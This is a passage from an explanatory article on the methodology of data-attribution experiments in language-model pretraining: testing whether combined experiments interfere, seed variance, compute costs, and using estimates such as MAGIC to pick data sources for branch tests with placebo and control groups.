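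The design works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever others are in the run. To test this before the main run, they did a short training run for each experiment, starting from a checkpoint of the original model and replacing about 1% of the data with text from that experiment. After each run, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They also did one short run with all the experiments included at once.

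The test found no significant effect of one experiment on the outcome of another. It can detect strong interactions, because it did find interference between standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version by 6.2 points. But short runs from a single checkpoint could miss interactions that build up slowly or occur only early in training. The method also did not suit one of the ten experiments, the one on verbatim memorisation.

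Running the ten experiments in one pretraining run instead of ten saved about 90% of the compute. The design can't show how much the results depend on the seed, because it included only one modified run and one original. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the modified model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%. This difference could come from the experiments or from chance. All ten results also come from one set of initial weights and one data order, so an unusual run could distort them all.

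Some outcomes can be compared within the combined run. Questions inserted 4 times and 144 times were used to train the same model, so an unusually good or bad seed would affect both. A change in the model's general reasoning can't be compared this way. Repeating the combined run with three seeds would measure the variation for all ten outcomes with three runs instead of thirty. A branch can likewise combine several small, unrelated treatments.

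### Select with estimates, test with branches

Estimates are best used to choose which candidates to test with branches. Random candidates serve as placebos. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* followed this pattern with induction heads, as did Xiao and Aranguri with preference pairs.

Suppose the researchers in the bracket example want to investigate 50 sources of text. They could apply MAGIC to ten windows of 100 steps each, spread along the parent run, with three seeds per window. Since MAGIC uses five times the compute of ordinary training, this is equivalent to 15,000 ordinary steps, or 15% of a parent run. Checking one window with 48 retrained branches adds about 5%. They could then select the five sources with the highest average scores, since averages over whole sources are more likely than scores for individual texts to give the same result in another run. Testing these five sources along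 with a control group and a placebo group, with eight branches per group, takes as much compute as 5.6 parent runs, compared with 42 for testing all 50 sources.

The random texts in the placebo branches should match the selected ones in number, length, and preferably type. Using a different random set in each placebo branch prevents one unusual set from distorting the comparison.

Some branches should also remove low-scoring sources, because estimates can miss causes that replace each other, such as the encyclopedias and textbooks in the earlier example. Influence functions and MAGIC measure the effect of a small change while everything else stays in the data, so they would probably give both sources low scores. Removing several related low-scoring sources in the same branch can reveal their combined effect.
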